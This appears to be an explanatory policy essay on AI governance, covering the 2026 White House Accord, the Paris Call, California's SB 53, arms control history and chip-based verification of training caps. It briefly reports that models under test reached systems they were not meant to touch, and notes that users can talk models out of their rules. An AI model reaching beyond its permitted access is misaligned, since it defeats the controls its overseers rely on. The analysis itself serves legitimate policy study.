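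David Sacks, a former Trump official, concluded instead that if the laboratories believed what they were saying, OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he argued, the public would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the biggest firms. The challenge is a little unfair, since a company that slows alone may only lose its lead to another, but it is a sensible test of the two together. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from the antitrust rules that limit cooperation between competitors, before addressing safety.

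### The White House Accord

The government had already begun reviewing advanced models under an executive order of June 2, 2026, but the framework for those reviews was voluntary and unpublished, so rivals could hardly adjust to commitments whose terms they could not read. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, urged Trump to release the framework.

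The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public. Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models. The two-page text sets out four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes at length:

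- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find

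Accounts differ on how firm the wording is. Webindia123 reports that companies "must" do these things, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports "should", the softer verb that American negotiators also insisted on in the Paris climate agreement. The closing lines are stronger, stating that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not a law ever requires it. They add that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

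The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Each company hires its own auditor, which reports to the company's board, so a competitor or foreign government may never see the findings. All the laboratories that had called for a slower pace seventeen days earlier signed the Accord, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models.

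The Accord does address known failures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test had reached systems they were not supposed to touch. The promise to prevent this is concrete enough for outsiders to notice a breach, at least when the owner of the other system complains. It is much harder for outsiders to check a promise to monitor "alignment", or how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend.

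The administration followed up faster than it had to. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing advanced AI open.

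The original text set no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

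These dates make the promise easier to test, because anyone can ask in January who the auditors are. But hiring an auditor costs a large company almost nothing, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The signal would be more informative if the auditors published their findings or a company delayed a product because of them, since an insincere company would want to avoid both.

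Meta's case shows how little can be learned from a signature on the Accord alone. In 2025 Meta refused to sign a European code that a regulator could use against it, and in 2026 it signed the Accord, an American text that no regulator can use that way. The two documents differ in more than their penalties, so this does not prove that Meta avoids promises it would have to keep. A rival should still give more weight to the refusal than to the signature, because refusing had drawbacks for Meta and signing did not.

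### The Paris Call

On November 9 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced a broader text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, along with France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord.

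The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut down their models. Macron named three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Public evaluation would go further than the Accord, whose auditors report to company boards. The Paris Call's weak point is that it sets no common limit on risk, so each company can decide what result would be bad enough to stop a release. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked effective enforcement.

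Government.nl lists the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) as a diplomatic statement, which places it among political commitments. The declaration places little burden on the six governments, since only France and Canada are home to well-known developers of large models. The absence of the United States and China matters more than the number of governments that joined, because a company's promise to share warnings will be of limited use if the two governments most likely to need them have not agreed to take part.

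| | Statements of September 12 | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks of companies | A slower pace; at Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators on site | Four layers of controls and audits | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing |
| Who checks | The evaluators, where a company admits them | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | Outside testers |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
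| Follow-up by early December | The Accord, which sets no pace | A task force and deadlines from December 31 | Too recent to judge |

### Where the law now holds companies to their word

California was the first American state to make safety frameworks a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than fifty people, and may not make misleading statements about whether they follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger.

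The Act does not set how strict a framework must be. It binds a company to whatever framework it has written, for as long as the company keeps it in place. Unlike a state leaving an arms treaty, a company in California can weaken its framework first and then has thirty days to publish the new version with its reasons.

Companies can also choose which promises to make legally enforceable. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If one of the six signatories of the White House Accord wrote its promise of an outside auditor into its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general could enforce it, and a rival would learn more from that than from the original signature.

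In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the Act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, but said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It added that the wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied. Before 2026 this would have been an argument between a company and its critics, like the one over Gemini. Now the attorney general can take such a dispute to court, where a judge would decide what the company had promised.

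A violation can bring a fine of up to one million dollars, which is about seventeen hours of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover and much less time for the leading companies. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain more than that from an early release. A public lawsuit in which its own engineers had to testify might deter it. The Act also protects employees who report dangers.

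New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Both laws face some risk because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

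The EU's fines are larger, up to 300 million euros for a developer with a turnover of 10 billion. The AI Office can also demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its sale in the Union. These powers cover American and Chinese developers that sell their models in Europe, but not a model kept in a company's laboratory outside Europe. A state worried about a rival's secret training run would get little help from any of these laws, because the information they provide to the public and a few regulators is mostly about models that companies choose to release.

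## What can make an unratified commitment believable

A rival can rely on an unratified promise if the state that made it has a reason other than law to keep it. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly broke it for nearly two decades. In 1991, by contrast, the American and Soviet presidents announced large nuclear cuts on television, without a treaty, and their governments made many of them.

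### A ratified ban with no inspectors

Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. This was a small sacrifice. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), Nixon's science advisers considered the weapons slow and unreliable in battle, and the country had a large nuclear arsenal. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1971, with wide press coverage, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

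The convention followed in 1972, after the United States and the Soviet Union had weakened a British draft. It gave no member a right to inspect another. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was already building a large biological weapons programme when it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the programme to about the time Nixon ended the American one. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that they produced genetically altered pathogens that resisted antibiotics.

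American officials suspected some of this, and their 1984 compliance report, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme. But the West learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The Soviet Union could have left the convention on three months' notice, but cheating suited it better because leaving would have alerted everyone, and nobody had the access to prove a breach.

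The lack of inspections also misled Moscow. In their history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that Soviet officials had increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). A visit to one converted laboratory could not rule out weapons work elsewhere. A Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Regular inspections might have weakened Moscow's suspicion, but inspectors would have had to search dozens of civilian institutes, and Moscow would probably have refused to admit them.

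Ratification was therefore almost worthless as evidence of what the Soviet Union was doing. The United States kept the same promise because it had little use for the weapons.

### Nuclear cuts by announcement

On September 27, 1991, George H. W. Bush said that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones, meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He would do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced matching measures, which Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, reaffirmed and extended in January 1992. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the three leaders' pledges as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", binding politically but not legally, with no means of verification.

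Both leaders had strong reasons of their own to make the cuts. A failed coup in Moscow that August had left Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush also wanted to save money, and parts of the US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from surface ships. The Soviet Union was in a deep economic crisis, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

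The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and its promised destruction in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia on schedule, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia's cuts to its own weapons are less certain. In 2007 a Russian general said Russia had cut them by 50% in the air force, 60% in the missile defence troops and 30% on nuclear submarines. But the two sides never agreed on starting numbers, according to UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*. Western estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so a 50% cut could have left anything from 6,000 to 10,850.

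Russia had about 1,850 tactical weapons by 2017, around 85% fewer than even the lowest estimate for 1991. This suggests large reductions, but it doesn't show that Russia kept each promise, and some weapons would have reached the end of their lives anyway. That doubt has had lasting effects. Liang reports that in February 2026 an American official was still calling Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

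An earlier Soviet offer shows how much the 1991 exchange depended on timing. In July 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing for five months, or longer if the United States stopped too. He announced the offer the next day, and Reagan's officials dismissed it as a propaganda stunt. In 1991 Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev, then telephoned him, before going on television. Bidgood and Revill think the briefing and call may have helped, but they cannot separate their effect from that of the warmer relations of 1991. Military needs probably mattered more, because in 1985 the United States was developing new warheads and wanted to test them, while by 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising their forces.

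A cap on AI training would resemble the biological weapons ban more than the 1991 cuts, because states still expect a great deal from the technology and a forbidden training run could look like ordinary civilian work. The two rivals would therefore need a way to check on each other.

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could verify compliance with an AI agreement. It starts with chips, because training a large model takes many specialised ones and fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced. Each state would declare its AI data centres, and inspectors would count the chips there and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. The hardest part would be finding the millions of chips that companies had already sold without any central record.

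Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. An owner could keep a log of every job and show that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden run. With N chips that each perform r operations a second for t seconds, the share of time u that the owner cannot account for must satisfy

u · N · r · t < C

where C is the cap. Take the cap of 10²⁷ operations from the earlier example, and a data centre with 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 manages. It could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so its owner would need to account for only 21% of the time. If ten such centres could train one model together, the owner would have to account for 92%. Improvements in training across distant sites therefore make the cap much harder to verify, and inspectors may have to watch even clusters of about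 5,000 chips.

The table gives the main checks and how soon Scher and Thiergart thought they could be ready, as of November 2024.

| Check | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and physical count | Declared chips are where the owner says | Less than a year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Nobody is moving chips in or out | Less than two years |
| Timed signals to each chip | The chip's rough location | Two to four years |
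| Slow connections between small groups of chips | The groups cannot efficiently train a large model together | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating part of a logged job | The owner really ran that job | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof case with a monitoring processor | What the chip is doing; it could also block forbidden work | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to fit it |

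No reply can travel faster than light, so a quick reply to a timed signal proves that the chip is close to the server that sent the signal. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key. If a government extracted the key, another computer could reply in the chip's place.

Limiting connection speeds between groups of chips looks like the best early option. Chips training one model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip answering users' questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. They could check this by looking at the cables and networking equipment, without reading any code. The owner would lose some legitimate uses, such as producing video for customers.

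States might also want to test each other's models. Some chips can already run such tests in a protected area where neither side can see the other's secrets, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing hardware would withstand attacks by a determined government. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology. It was defectors who revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

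### Penalties, hostages and locked doors

Even perfect monitoring will not restrain a government that would rather be caught breaking a commitment than keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an extreme version of this problem, in which the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first, and the paper examines whether Washington could convince that rival it would be safe.

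Sunk and instalment costs would not help, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack and would pay them just as willingly. A penalty for breaking the promise works differently. Let V be what an aggressive government would gain by using its advantage, and m the penalty if it did. It will keep its promise when

m ≥ V

In that case, restrained and aggressive governments both make the promise and keep it. The rival learns nothing about which kind it faces, but it can rely on the promise either way.

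Patell and Guest doubt that any ordinary penalty would be large enough. A state that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation, and a fine that looks huge today could be trivial for an economy transformed by AI. A state's intentions may also change if a new government takes over or the old one becomes more ambitious as its power grows.

One proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, as a kind of hostage. It would use the chips remotely and lose them if it broke its word. This is a reducible cost, since the United States bears the risk at the start but loses little if it keeps its promise. However, it would have to put enough at stake, and a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back. Another proposal would make the penalty automatic, for example with a switch that cut the power to American military data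 centres if it detected an American first strike.

Patell and Guest also describe "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of breaking the promise altogether:

- Developers could train models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, and write this rule into their published specifications.
- Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that shut down outside a set area.

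The first of these fails if users can talk a model out of its rules, as they often can now, or if someone with access to its weights retrains it. A model that obeyed the rule might still help invent a dangerous weapon or build a successor without the rule. The rival would also have to be sure there were no secret models. Similarly, the owner of a weapon with built-in limits might trick it into detecting an attack that isn't happening. Patell and Guest call the more ambitious mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

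They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival would lose 100 if the United States overwhelmed it and 40 in a war to prevent this. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being overwhelmed is above 40%. If it sees an 80% chance that an overwhelming advantage is possible, the same chance that the United States would then get it, and the same chance that the United States would then use it, the overall chance is 51%. Measures that lowered only the last figure to 60% would reduce the overall chance to 38%. A modest signal could therefore be enough to prevent an attack, but only if the rival is already close to the 40% threshold.

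A training cap requires a smaller penalty, since it is meant to prevent such an advantage from arising. The penalty only has to outweigh what a state would gain from one breach, and the two sides can reduce that gain by moving in steps.

### A staged exchange

Suppose states A and B each have a million AI chips that the other cannot monitor, and agree to place them all under joint inspection. If B does so while A secretly holds back its own chips, A gains G. If the agreement survives, A expects to gain W from it over the coming years. Let p be the chance that B's inspectors catch A in time to stop before the next step. If both move in n equal steps, cheating at one of them gains A only G/n, so A does better to comply when

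G/n < p · W

Say that G is 60 and W is 20. If both states place all their chips under inspection at once, A will cheat even if B is certain to find out, because 60 is more than 20. The table shows how many three-month steps they need instead.

| Chance of catching A | Largest gain that would not tempt A | Steps needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Just under 16 | 4 | 1 year |
| 50% | Just under 10 | 7 | 1 year 9 months |
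| 10% | Just under 2 | 31 | 7 years 9 months |

With good inspection, each state would first move 250,000 chips into declared data centres. Inspectors from the other side would count them, install cameras and check the connections. If they found only 200,000 in A's data centres, B would stop moving chips, having opened only a quarter of its own to inspection. B could also send A's inspectors home. If both counts were right, each state would move the next 250,000.

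The agreement must still be worth something after the last step. If it ended there, A would lose nothing by cheating at that step. B would foresee this and cheat one step earlier, A would foresee that, and so on back to the first step. Inspections therefore have to continue after all the chips are in.

A government that planned to cheat at the end would comply in the early rounds, so B should also treat three honest steps as weak evidence that the other side will carry out a much larger fourth. Keeping the steps equal in size limits what a government could gain by cheating on the last one.

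All of this can be done without ratification, but only with access from the start. The nuclear test ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, so the United States could not demand one in China. A and B could avoid this problem by applying the inspection clauses provisionally from the day they sign.

### When the limit should end

A training cap should not last forever, because AI may become safer or a state outside the agreement may catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways to decide when to relax a cap, assuming that China and NATO members have signed it. In this comparison, "accuracy" means how well a condition for relaxing the cap tracks the real danger, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom the condition leaves each state.

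| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
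| Conditions that members agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a cap, but nobody has yet defined how much progress would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If members could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

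Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, members could give notice and be free to respond by the time it was ready. But the short notice would hurt a member that was mainly worried about another member. In the earlier example of a withdrawal from a training cap, cutting the notice from six months to four would leave B behind for eleven months instead of nine. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

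A fixed end date also weakens the staged exchange, because A has less future cooperation to lose as the date approaches. If W fell from 20 to 5, an 80% chance of being caught would deter only gains below 4, but each of the four steps above offers a gain of 15. A and B should therefore finish moving their chips well before the date and decide early whether to renew. Finke warns that companies might also spend the final months preparing to train much larger models the day the cap ends.

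### Secrets, short leads and software

Governments will object that inspectors could steal secrets. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that model weights and training methods might become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Counting chips and checking cables reveals much less than reading code, so an agreement could start with those checks. Repeating a logged job is riskier. In principle the trusted data centre would report only whether the job matched the log, but building one that neither government could tap may take new hardware. Until such a centre exists, rivals will probably have to accept weaker checks to keep their code private.

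A short lead could also decide the contest, in which case B would catch a cheat too late. Whether B has time to respond depends on how many chips A can hide. At the speed assumed earlier, 250,000 hidden chips would complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days, so inspections every three months would leave B less than a month to spare. With 10,000 hidden chips, the same run would take nearly eight years. Newer chips would shorten both times. Scher and Thiergart want checks strong enough to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long, which would give B time to respond to most breaches. But if even a small secret run could give A a decisive advantage, dividing the exchange into steps would not protect B.

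Software is also harder to count than missiles. Anyone can copy a model in minutes, and satellites cannot detect the copy. Counting chips partly solves this problem, since a copied model still needs chips to run on, but it does not show which model the chips are running. Developers can also make an existing model more dangerous through further training that uses far less computing power than the cap allows.

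The cap would limit ability less as methods improved. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations when A and B signed would take an eighth as many three years later. A could then build it without breaking the cap, and B's inspectors would correctly report that A was complying. To keep the same limit on ability, A and B would have to agree on a new, lower cap every year.
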